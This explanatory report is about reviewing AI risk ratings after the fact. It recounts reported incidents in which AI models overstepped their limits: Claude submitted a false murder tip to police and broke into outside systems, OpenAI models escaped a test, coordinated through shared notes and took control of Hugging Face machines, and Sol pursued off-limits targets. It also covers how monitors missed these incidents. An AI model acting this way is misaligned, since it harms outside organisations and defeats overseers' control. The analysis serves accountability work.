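On October 9, a month after publishing the results of the wide search, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In these cases, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions, sometimes on sites run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behavior much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It did not name the organizations.

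The Philadelphia police identified themselves as one of the organizations involved. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned on July 18 to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form saying it might have information about one of them. The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

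Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and alerted the police on October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Detection took 72 days, and reporting took another nine. Anthropic has since turned off internet access in all its internal testing until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

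The tip doesn't contradict the result of the wide search, since Anthropic had ruled out only further cases as serious as the break-ins. But it shows how much that result depends on the severity threshold. When Anthropic published the result on September 9, the tip was seven weeks old and still undiscovered. The transcript may not have been among the 481 million searched, which would be another failure of coverage. Or the search may have covered it without anyone picking it out, either because nobody recognized the incident or because they were looking only for more serious ones.

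### How long the incidents went unnoticed

Testers detected an incident in another test much faster. The UK's AI Security Institute began a cybersecurity test on July 25 in which it deliberately gave models internet access. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute identified unauthorized activity on July 28, after its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and contained it within about an hour of detecting it. The institute eventually counted 19 events, two of which involved an OpenAI model.

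| Incident | When it happened | When someone found it | Time unnoticed | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August or soon after | At least six months | Collecting transcripts for METR |
| Earliest of the first three break-ins | April 2026 | July 24 | About three months | OpenAI's disclosure |
| False tip to police | July 18 | September 28 | 72 days | Internal review |
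| UK institute's test | July 25 to 28 | July 28 | Three days at most | Monitoring of data transfers |

Detection delay matters for judging approvers because they may keep signing approvals while evidence of an incident sits unnoticed in stored transcripts. Anthropic published its February Risk Report and its April update on Mythos Preview after the January break-in but before anyone there knew about it. A reviewer who graded the approvers only on what they knew could not count the break-in against them, but one who asked whether they should have had someone look might judge them more harshly, since the transcript already existed when they signed.

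Anthropic has since added a classifier that watches high-risk tests as they run. If a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets online, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. If this works, it should cut the delay in detecting future incidents of that kind to minutes. It doesn't detect older incidents, or types of behavior it wasn't set up to look for.

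### Casar's questions and Anthropic's answers

US Representative Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic on August 10 with questions about the July disclosures. Anthropic replied on August 24, and on September 2 he called the reply insufficient. Anthropic had not released the logs or fully explained which period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

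These are the right questions for estimating a detection probability. The answer to the second was awkward, because Anthropic announced the fourth incident a week later. It had found the overlooked transcripts in August, but the published dates don't show whether it knew about the January break-in when it replied to Casar.

Casar also argued that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would have caught the incidents. The history largely supports him. A competitor's disclosure prompted the first search, and preparing files for an outside investigator exposed the gap in it. Anthropic's defense is that it searched proactively, before any victim had complained. That is also true, and it deserves credit, but if a company searches only after a scandal elsewhere, outside events determine when it finds its own incidents.

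Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, had seen unusual network traffic before July 23. He noted that an internal team at OpenAI had observed unauthorized communication by OpenAI's models as early as late May, but that its significance was never escalated. Anthropic had written in July that neither it nor Irregular knew the tests were misconfigured. Someone could still have seen unusual traffic and not thought it important.

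Anthropic had told him about follow-up experiments without giving much detail, but on September 9 it published the results, along with the Mythos 5 transcript. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they thought their targets were simulated. After the experiments, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote about themselves.

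In July, Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured that its newest model stopped once it realized its target was real. But when researchers restarted that model from earlier points in the same transcript, it kept attacking in most of the reruns. Anthropic may therefore have mistaken a lucky outcome for a sign of good behavior. It discovered this only after six more weeks of work on transcripts it already had.

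The investigation also led back to an earlier decision. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises meant to teach it to respect limits and one without. There was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy, and staff found the version without them much more usable. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the variation Anthropic had seen before, so the company chose it. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that this was a mistake and no longer thinks the exercises were a major cause of the laziness. This is close to a premise error, although the people who made the choice knew their evidence was weak.

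### If Anthropic had kept no transcripts

Without transcripts, Anthropic would probably still not know about any of the four break-ins. The two organizations it reached by July 30 had not detected them. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records but were unaware of it until Anthropic told them.

Network logs might have revealed something, as monitoring data transfers did for the UK institute. Anthropic conceded in July that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, which suggests that some logs existed. But a log of a connection to an outside address doesn't show what the model was trying to do or whether it thought the target was real. Researchers also couldn't have restarted the models from the middle of an incident, so the July assessment would have been much harder to correct.

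Keeping transcripts for a few months would not have been enough either. If Anthropic had deleted them after 90 days, on July 23 it would have had nothing from before April 24, losing the January incident and possibly the earliest of the other three. With a 180-day limit, it would have deleted the January transcript by the end of July, just before it noticed that its first search had left out a set of files. Anyone who then compared the approvers' low ratings with the known harms would have missed that incident, with no way of knowing it had happened.

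## OpenAI's disputed ratings of GPT-5 and GPT-5.6

An old rating can't be checked if people disagree about what it meant, even if the company kept every transcript. OpenAI has had this problem twice. In August 2025 it treated GPT-5 as dangerous enough in biology to need extra safeguards, without having established that it was, and it reportedly lowered the rating that autumn. In July 2026 it rated GPT-5.6 one level below the top for cybersecurity. Within days, GPT-5.6 and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, and by the end of the month outside experts were arguing that OpenAI's models belonged at the top level.

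### What High and Critical require

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is rated High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it opens a route with no real precedent. Each area of danger has its own definitions of both levels.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
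| Cybersecurity | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out novel attacks on well-defended targets from a general goal |

A High rating in either area requires OpenAI to tighten security around the model and to have safeguards against misuse before public release. A Critical rating requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that are good enough for that level, so an approver choosing between the two has a strong commercial reason to prefer High.

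In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it was still using the 2025 definition when it rated Astra Critical.

People have also disputed what a High rating requires. In cybersecurity, it requires OpenAI to protect against the model's own misbehavior before using the model on a large scale inside the company. Safety experts accused OpenAI of skipping this step for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach High in that area. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The framework lists the protection without that condition, but mentions long-range autonomy in the description of the risk beside it. A reviewer could therefore agree with a rating and still not know what the approvers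 had to do about it.

### What happened to GPT-5's biology rating

OpenAI published its original rating in the *GPT-5 System Card* on August 7, 2025. The company treated the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering as High in biology and chemistry. It said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the rating as a precaution.

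In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes and some got step-by-step* summarizes the Journal's findings. Hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, and some got instructions that employees thought a high school biology student could follow. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because that would hinder health researchers. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report any of the cases to the authorities, which the law did not require.

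The Decoder doesn't say which rating OpenAI lowered or on what evidence, and it reports no explanation from the company. The rating could have been the formal High designation or an internal estimate of the risk remaining after safeguards, which OpenAI could lower while still treating the model as High. If OpenAI removed the designation, a reviewer should look for new evidence about what novices can do with the model. If it lowered the estimate of remaining risk, the reviewer should check how often the safeguards failed, and the answers employees kept finding would be direct evidence against the change.

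Those answers are weaker evidence that the model deserved a High designation. Instructions that a student can follow may be no better than what anyone could find in 2021, and someone who follows them may still fail in the laboratory. The Decoder notes that it is unclear whether chatbots create new risks or just make existing information easier to find. A poison recipe may also lead to far fewer deaths than the thousands that the framework covers. The dates of the answers also matter, because approvers could only have considered those that staff found before the change.

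### Scoring a precaution

OpenAI kept taking the same precaution with later models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Scores passed the preset threshold on three, though two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative. On the fourth, fixing errors in published laboratory protocols, the best GPT-5.6 model scored 43.5 percent against a threshold of 54. OpenAI decided to treat all three models in the family as High, and added that laboratory studies might eventually change this conclusion.

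A precautionary High rating means the company couldn't rule the capability out. The rating is right whether or not the model later turns out to help novices, because nobody could have ruled that out at the time. It can be too low, if the model should have been rated Critical, but it is very hard to show that it was too high, so an approver could rate every model High on this basis and almost never be wrong.

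Counting every unneeded precaution as an error would be unfair, though. Suppose adding the extra safeguards to any model does 1 unit of harm, and releasing a truly High model without them does 20. The safeguards are worth adding whenever the chance that the model is High exceeds 5 percent. An approver who correctly puts that chance at 10 percent should choose High every time, even though about nine in ten of those models will turn out not to need the safeguards.

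A company could avoid this problem by scoring a probability instead of the label. The approver might record a 30 percent chance that a particular study will show that the model exceeds the threshold. Researchers could give one group of novices the model and another only the tools of 2021, then compare how many in each group complete a harmless stand-in for the dangerous procedure. If the 30 percent estimates were right, five studies in a row would come out below the threshold about 17 percent of the time, which wouldn't prove much. Ten in a row would happen only about 3 percent of the time, which would suggest that the approver was too cautious. These figures assume that the results are independent, which they wouldn't be for three closely related models such as the GPT-5.6 family.

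Lowering a precautionary rating is easier to score than assigning one, because the approver is claiming that the model does not have the capability. If OpenAI did remove GPT-5's High designation, that decision was a low-risk classification and, unlike the August rating, counts toward the false omission rate. The removal should therefore have its own date, signature and reasons.

### Which models broke into Hugging Face

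The GPT-5.6 card came out on July 9. It rated Sol, the strongest model in the family, High but not Critical for cybersecurity. To rule out Critical, OpenAI had Sol spend days looking for flaws in widely used, well-defended software. Sol found credible flaws and got partway to exploiting some, but never produced a complete working attack. The testing company Irregular also gave Sol 197 challenges that involved attacking current commercial products. Sol solved 19, but none of the nine in the hardest category.

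The break-in took place from July 11 to 13. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to an unreleased research model about the size of Sol. Many copies of the models were working on a very difficult cybersecurity test. They got out through a server that supplied software packages, left notes for one another on it, and searched Hugging Face for answers.

According to OpenAI's technical report, copies of the research model drove the main attack and took full control of at least one of Hugging Face's production machines. Sol played a smaller part. One copy reproduced an exploit the research model had used and ran code on another production machine, but it failed to get wider access. Other copies took small amounts of private data. Astra was not involved, although a different unreleased model from its family gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's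 own systems on July 19.

The rating OpenAI had published was for Sol, so the research model's actions can't show that the rating was wrong. But the framework also covers internal systems that substantially advance what AI can do, and the research model may well have qualified. If someone at OpenAI decided it didn't need a rating, that decision was also a risk judgment, and a reviewer would want a record of it.

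A reviewer should also ask whether the people who approved Sol's rating knew what had happened in an earlier run of the same test. On June 26, agents in that run used a previously unknown flaw to get administrator access to the package server. OpenAI reported the flaw to the server software's developer on July 6, three days before it published the card. It has linked at least one of those agents to the research model, and a reviewer should ask whether any of the others were copies of Sol.

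### Two readings of the Critical threshold

A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, without human help, it can build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many critical systems that are "hardened", or well defended. A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about. The second condition is that the model can plan and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

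Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that on a plain reading the models had crossed the Critical threshold. They had worked by themselves over a weekend, tried different approaches and combined several zero-day exploits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI also thought the unreleased model looked Critical.

The wording could also support the opposite answer. Johnson himself noted that "all severity levels" might require a more serious flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. Flaws in one package server and one company's platform may not amount to "many" systems, and the framework gives no test for "hardened". The agents also used passwords and keys that Hugging Face users had left exposed online.

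It is also unclear whether a group's results count toward the threshold. The threshold refers to what "a model" can do, and the agents, by sharing notes, achieved far more than OpenAI thinks any one of them could have alone. But the framework also calls for testing with the best setup available, which could easily include many copies working together.

The High and Critical levels also overlap. In an earlier post about cyber defense, OpenAI described High as including models that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, so proof that a model has done this doesn't show whether it is High or Critical. OpenAI has written a more precise threshold for AI that improves AI, where one definition of Critical is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Reviewers would still need some judgment to apply that definition,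 but they would be measuring the same thing.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeated that OpenAI had assessed Sol as High. In September, OpenAI called Astra the first model it was designating Critical, which implies that it had not given the research model that rating. But it had already stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25, which was the main thing a Critical rating would have required.

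### A rule that would have settled the dispute

Forecasters avoid such arguments by using a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether a forecast came true. OpenAI could have attached one like this to Sol's rating on July 9:

> This rating is wrong if, within three months, at least two of three outside security experts with access to the full logs agree that the model did either of the following without human direction after it was given the task. (1) It built working attacks from previously unknown flaws in at least two products on an attached list of major browsers and operating systems, and at least one attack gave it full control of a computer. (2) It took full control of a machine running another organization's live service, using at least one previously unknown flaw that it found. A result still counts if safeguards were off, copies of the model worked together,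 or they used passwords they found. Discoveries by other models do not count.

The table applies the rule to what OpenAI has published about Sol and two other models.

| Model | Browsers and operating systems | Another organization's live service | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No complete attack in OpenAI's tests | Ran code on a Hugging Face machine without taking full control | Not Critical |
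| Unreleased research model | No published result | Found new flaws and took full control of a production machine | Critical |
| Astra | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system, with full control through the latter | Not involved | Critical |

On these facts, OpenAI was right about Sol and its critics were right about the research model. The verdict on Sol is fairly secure, because Sol would have failed the second condition even if it had discovered the Hugging Face exploit itself. The verdict also holds in a harder case, in which Irregular reported that Sol had found a flaw in a common mobile operating system that let a malicious app read other apps' private data. The flaw is serious, but it affects only one product on the list and does not give full control.

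The research model's result depends on the rule replacing "hardened targets" with any organization's live service, which is easier to check but also easier to satisfy. OpenAI could reasonably have required that an outside firm had tested the service's defenses within the past year, and the result would then have depended on Hugging Face's records. But it would have had to set that requirement before the break-in. The rule above was itself written after all three cases were known, so its agreement with OpenAI's ratings of Sol and Astra is poor evidence that it would work on the next model.

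Even a clear rule would settle only what a model can do. After the incident, OpenAI simulated the test with off-limits targets within reach. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after them in 56 percent of trials, while the more capable Astra never did. A reviewer could therefore conclude that OpenAI rated Sol correctly but was wrong to run it with so few safeguards, and would need to score the two decisions separately.

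## Morbidity and mortality conferences in hospitals

Most of the rechecking described so far began with an unplanned event, such as a failed filter, a competitor's disclosure or a break-in, but hospitals schedule theirs. In a morbidity and mortality conference, doctors meet regularly, often weekly, to discuss patients who died or suffered complications and ask what they should have done differently. An AI company could easily copy the format. But the meeting usually covers only cases that went badly, and the doctors' conclusions depend a good deal on how a case ended and who is judging it.

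### From Codman's records to a required meeting

The practice goes back to Ernest Codman, a surgeon at Massachusetts General Hospital in the early 1900s. He followed his patients through their recoveries to learn whether treatment had worked, an outcome he called the "end result". *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* (De Vos, Verhagen and Hamming, 2023) describes him as a pioneer who monitored rates of complications and death at his institution. To calculate those rates, he also had to count the patients who did well, so his idea was broader than the meeting that grew out of it.

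Since 1983, the body that accredits medical training in the United States has required residency programs, where new doctors train, to have a process for reviewing cases, according to *Perioperative Team-Based Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (Samost-Williams, Rosen and colleagues, 2023). Surgical programs must hold a conference every week. There is still no standard format, and some departments meet occasionally to discuss an interesting case while others work systematically through their own data.

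### One case through the conference

Suppose a surgeon removes part of a patient's bowel and forgets to order the drug that prevents blood clots. Nine days later a clot travels to the patient's lungs. The patient spends a week in intensive care and survives.

Someone first has to put the case forward. A doctor might email the colleague who runs the conference, or staff might enter the complication in a registry. The organizer then selects cases by judgment or a fixed rule, such as a minimum severity. In the *National survey of surgical morbidity and mortality conferences* (2006), which had 546 respondents at 34 institutions, 74 percent of surgical departments discussed all deaths but only 50 percent discussed all complications, so in the other half a given complication might never be discussed.

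A resident who helped treat the patient often presents the case. People who were involved know the details best, but they may feel ashamed, and a resident may hesitate to criticize a senior surgeon. A fixed format makes presenting easier by having the resident describe what happened, grade the complication on a standard scale, and compare it with published research and the department's own figures.

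A moderator then leads the discussion. De Vos and colleagues advise against conclusions such as "be more careful next time". A more useful finding would be that the order form for bowel surgery has no line for the drug, or that the surgeon and the ward each expected the other to order it.

Finally, someone has to change the form by an agreed date and report back. Hospitals often neglect this step. *An innovative resident-driven mortality case review curriculum* cites a survey in which only half of US internal medicine residency programs had a process for following up on errors found in their conferences. But at one hospital in Samost-Williams and colleagues' review, a quarterly conference passed proposals to a quality committee, which developed 23 improvement projects in 21 months and completed 15.

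### Cases that never reach the meeting

Codman's old hospital later tested how much its conference missed. *Identification of Surgical Complications and Deaths* (Hutter, Rowell and colleagues, 2006) compared a year of conference reports from a general surgery division with a national surgical registry. Surgeons and residents reported their own cases to the conference, while a trained nurse collected the registry data by checking a sample of 1,439 patients, about a quarter of the total, using standard definitions.

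| | Conference | Registry |
|---|---|---|
| Patients covered | 5,905 | 1,439 |
| Deaths | 53 (0.9%) | 28 (1.9%) |
| Complication rate | 6.4% | 28.9% |

If the registry's rates held for all 5,905 patients, about 115 died and 1,700 had complications, while the conference recorded 53 deaths and about 380 patients with complications.

The Hospitalist's *Deaths, Complications Missed in Meetings* reports why the conference missed 14 of the registry's 28 deaths. Seven patients died after moving to a medical ward or leaving the hospital, so the surgeons may have lost track of them. Six died of their underlying disease, and one record was incomplete. Many deaths from disease offer no lesson, but leaving them out means that someone decided the surgery wasn't to blame before the meeting could discuss it. An AI company would have the same problem if its approvers chose which of their own decisions to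 bring to a review.

Even when a case reaches the meeting, the physicians there may not discuss the error in it. For *Discussion of medical errors in morbidity and mortality conferences* (2003), Pierluissi, Fischer and colleagues sent trained physicians to observe 332 case presentations at four US academic hospitals. In surgery, 72 percent of the presentations included an adverse event (harm to a patient from care) and 42 percent included an error that had caused one. In internal medicine, the figures were 37 and 18 percent. When an error had caused harm, surgeons discussed it as an error 77 percent of the time and internists 48 percent.

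Internists' presentations averaged 34 minutes, compared with 12 in surgery, but invited speakers took up 43 percent of the internists' time and audience discussion only 15 percent. In both specialties, discussion leaders rarely said outright that they were talking about an error, and rarely admitted to having made one. The observations ended in April 2001, and a response published by UCSF (2003) argued that hospitals had already made many of the changes the researchers wanted.

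### Judging a decision by how it ended

Everyone at a conference knows that the patient died or suffered a complication. This exposes them to hindsight bias and to outcome bias, which makes a decision seem worse because it ended badly, even when the reviewer has the same information that the decision maker had.

Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in a 1975 paper that a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). He gave students short accounts of real events, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told some students that one of the four had happened and told the others nothing about the result. Students who were told nothing gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. A Gurkha victory got 21 percent from students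 who were told nothing and 38 percent from those told that the Gurkhas had won.

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and the reported outcome seemed more likely in all of them, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The effect was still 9.2 points when he asked other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the result. It was 8.7 points when he asked students to guess the answers of people who didn't know the result.

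Telling people that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled the odds they gave it on average, and at most multiplied them by 3.5. The effect was largest for the outcomes that had seemed least likely, which is a problem for reviews of low-risk ratings. In the invented coding assistant example, the approver estimated a 2 percent chance that the assistant would destroy a customer's data, and stronger safeguards were required at 5 percent. If a customer lost data, doubling the odds would raise a reviewer's estimate to about 4 percent. Multiplying them by 3.5 would raise it to nearly 7 percent, above the threshold, and a sound low-risk judgment would look like an error. This is a rough extrapolation, because the least likely outcome in Fischhoff's experiment started at about 6 percent. Some of the increase could also be justified, since a harm is evidence about the risk.

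The size of hindsight bias is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online replication atlas, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work, with 890 participants, and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, though combining all the comparisons gave a small effect. The other has a similar title and an almost identically worded result, so it may be an earlier report of the same data. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), other researchers have found the bias in many experimental and real-world settings. Warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct what they knew at the time might reduce it.

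Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) tested doctors for outcome bias in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*. They took 21 cases of complications from anesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing only the outcome. If the real patient had suffered a mild, temporary injury, the invented one suffered a severe, permanent one, and vice versa. Expert anesthesiologists were about 30 percentage points less likely to approve of the same care when the injury was permanent.

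Baron and Hershey (1988) found a similar effect for medical decisions and gambles with money. Their subjects understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker. Those who were asked felt they should not consider the outcome, but they did anyway.

A commentary from AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, recommends hiding the outcome from reviewers and having an independent panel judge the process of care. A conference can't hide the outcome, because a bad outcome is the reason for discussing the case. An AI company could hide it by giving reviewers the original risk file and mixing decisions that led to harm with decisions that didn't. This wouldn't work for famous incidents, such as the model that broke into Hugging Face, because any reviewer who follows the field would recognize them.

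The approvers' memories cannot replace the file. In another study, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. People later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower probabilities to events they believed had not.

### Whether a second reviewer would agree

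Doctors also disagree about whether a death was preventable. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 if reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (2018), Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues had a Dutch hospital committee re-review 50 randomly chosen deaths from earlier years without seeing its original verdicts. The committee was fairly consistent about whether an adverse event had occurred (kappa 0.64), but less so about whether the event was potentially preventable (kappa 0.32). It changed its verdict on seven of the 17 compared events it had originally called preventable. Klein and colleagues suspect this was because "preventable" lacked a clear definition. The wording of OpenAI's thresholds similarly allowed opposite verdicts on the same model.

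Reviewers agree only moderately even with training and a structured form. In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015) gave experienced doctors both to review 3,400 randomly selected deaths at 34 English hospital trusts. The doctors judged 123 deaths, or 3.6 percent, more likely than not to have been avoidable. Two doctors separately reviewed each of 486 randomly selected cases, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

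That figure means more disagreement than it may seem to. If two reviewers each call a share *p* of deaths avoidable, the chance that the second agrees with a particular "avoidable" verdict from the first is

*p* + kappa × (1 − *p*).

If 3.6 percent of deaths are judged avoidable and kappa is 0.45, two reviewers would agree on about 96 percent of all deaths, because most are clearly unavoidable. But the second reviewer would agree on only about 47 percent of the deaths that the first called avoidable. Re-reviewers at a company could likewise agree on 96 percent of its risk ratings but on fewer than half of those the first reviewer called wrong, if real errors were rare.

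Adding reviewers makes the result more reliable if they judge separately. Hogan and colleagues thought high reliability would require at least five reviewers per case. If one reviewer's reliability is *r*, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of *n* reviewers as *nr* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Treating the kappa of 0.45 as *r* gives about 0.62 for two reviewers and 0.80 for five.

Letting reviewers talk until they agree is much less useful. Klein and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 13 doctors reviewed the records of 95 patients and then discussed them in pairs. The doctors judged whether medical care had caused each patient's problem. Discussion raised the reliability of these judgments from 0.46 to 0.71 within pairs but only from 0.36 to 0.40 between different pairs, so the partners had mostly learned to agree with each other. A company should therefore collect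 each re-reviewer's rating before any discussion.

Changing a conference's format can also change its judgments. At one hospital in Samost-Williams and colleagues' review, most participants judged complications avoidable in 23 percent of cases before the conference adopted a structured format and in 54 percent afterwards. The format may have helped them notice problems they used to miss, or it may have encouraged them to find fault. Nobody can tell which without an independent check. An AI company that changed its re-review form would need the same caution when comparing error rates from before and after the change.

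Averages can be more consistent than judgments of individual cases. In a 2001 study subtitled "Preventability is in the eye of the reviewer", Hayward and Hofer estimated that 6 percent of the hospital deaths they examined were preventable, before considering how long the patients would have lived. APSF (2001), a foundation for safety in anesthesia, suggested that some of the reviewers may have unconsciously wanted to show that things were not so bad. It also noted that 6 percent was remarkably close to the 8 percent in an earlier large study. But this similarity doesn't prove that either estimate is right, because both groups of doctors could share the same blind spots.

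This is a particular problem when reviewers' verdicts become scores. *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review* (Abel and Lyratzopoulos, 2015) criticized a British government plan to rank hospitals this way. If 3.6 percent of a hospital's deaths were avoidable, a sample of 100 deaths could easily include anywhere from one to seven avoidable ones, even with perfect reviewers. *Is There a Relationship Between Facility Peer Review Findings and Quality* (Ryder, Carey and colleagues, 2022) found that reviewers' findings at a US veterans' hospital were strongly associated with that hospital's findings a year earlier, but not with its measures of quality. The findings may therefore have reflected how strict each hospital's reviewers were more than how good its care was.

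### Keeping the discussion confidential

State laws in the United States generally stop a patient's lawyers from obtaining what doctors said in a peer review, and a 2005 federal law protects certain material that hospitals collect for safety work. The lawyers can still obtain the patient's medical record. These laws are meant to encourage doctors to speak more freely about mistakes by keeping their words out of lawsuits.

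The drawback is that patients' families may never learn what the doctors concluded, and outsiders can't check whether the conference was honest or missed half the deaths. Outsiders would also have trouble detecting abuse. David Flum, a surgeon who commented on Hutter's results, said that "personal and political vendettas" had sometimes driven these meetings.

An AI company would face the same choice. Its approvers might be more candid in a closed meeting, but Representative Casar's complaint about Anthropic shows that a general assurance does little to satisfy someone who can't see the logs. Like the hospitals, the company could separate the record from the discussion. It could keep what people said private, let outside reviewers see the original risk file, and publish how many ratings it had rechecked and how many it had changed.

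### Whether patients do better

De Vos and colleagues report that, after a century of morbidity and mortality conferences, there is still no definitive evidence that they achieve their aims. Complication rates depend on many things besides a weekly meeting, and departments run their meetings so differently that they are hard to compare.

Samost-Williams and colleagues searched for studies of surgical morbidity and mortality conferences that include several professions or specialties. They screened 779 studies and kept seven, none of which had a control group for comparing patients or improvement projects. One hospital's national rating for heart surgery rose from one star to three after monthly conferences began, but the conferences were part of a wider improvement project.

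Another review, *At the Crossroad with Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*, lists the most striking result, a 2009 study reporting a 40 percent fall in deaths. That program also used the conference's findings to make a report card for each surgeon, so it is hard to know how much the meeting itself contributed. The program did not use the report cards to punish anyone, and its result suggests that scoring people need not ruin a review, though fear of blame can discourage them from reporting errors.

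More recent work often evaluates the meeting itself rather than its effects on patients. For instance, *Improving the quality of surgical morbidity and mortality conference* (Dermody, Thorne and Morrison, 2025) tested a standard template by rating presentations on eight aspects of quality. Better presentations may well lead to better care, but an AI company that adopted these meetings would have to measure separately whether they made its later risk ratings more accurate.

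### Why bad cases give no error rate

The conference reviewed the case of the surgeon who forgot the clot-preventing drug only because the patient had a clot. Bernstein (2016) uses the same kind of mistake to show that doctors could repeat an error many times before a complication leads to a review. Suppose surgeons in a department forget the drug in 100 of 1,000 operations, and clots occur in 4 percent of patients who don't get the drug and 1 percent of those who do.

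| | Clot | No clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug forgotten | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| Drug ordered | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 13 | 987 | 1,000 |

The conference discusses only the 13 patients with clots. It finds the error in four of them, or 31 percent, while the true error rate is 10 percent. It could not correct for the difference without more information, because if the department had forgotten the drug only 20 times but a fifth of those patients had developed clots, the conference would again have seen four errors. Likewise, Pierluissi and colleagues found a harmful error in 42 percent of surgical presentations, but that figure doesn't measure how often surgeons make one.

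Some hospitals also review cases without adverse events. At three hospitals in *Analysis of Human Performance Deficiencies Associated With Surgical Adverse Events*, the weekly conference includes a summary of every operation from the week before. This is enough to calculate a complication rate, but the detailed presentations still cover only adverse events. Surgical teams at de Vos's hospital in Leiden discuss every patient discharged that week, including those who did well. Hogan and colleagues' random sample gives a real rate for deaths but doesn't cover errors that patients survived.

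An AI company probably could not review every low-risk judgment in depth, but it could review all the known failures and a random sample of the rest, much as some laboratories reread a sample of normal test results. Suppose ten of its 210 low-risk judgments preceded a known failure. Reviewers find errors in eight of those ten, and in two of 20 drawn at random from the other 200. Each judgment in the sample represents ten, so the company would estimate 8 + 20, or 28 errors, a rate of about 13 percent. Reviewing only the failures would have given a rate of 80 percent. The estimate of 28 is rough, because one more error in the sample would raise it by ten.

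## Re-reading negative smears and scans

A laboratory that reports a smear as normal is in much the same position as an AI company that rates a model low-risk. Nobody follows up with the patient, and a mistake may not show for years. Hospital conferences rarely discuss normal results because nothing has gone wrong yet. Cancer screening programs do recheck them and have measured how often the original reading was wrong. Radiologists have also tried scoring one another's past readings, with less success.

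### The US rule on negative smears

For a Pap smear, a clinician takes cells from a woman's cervix, and a laboratory screener looks at them under a microscope for cancer or changes that could lead to it. A supervising pathologist has to confirm any abnormal finding, but the laboratory reports most negative results after only the screener has checked the slide.

Section 493.1274 of the US federal regulations requires two checks on negative cervical smears. In the first, a supervisor or experienced screener must reread at least 10 percent of the cases that screeners have called negative. The laboratory picks these cases at random but must include some from patients with a higher than average chance of cervical cancer. It must finish rereading them before it reports the results, so that it can correct any mistake it finds before the patient gets a wrong result.

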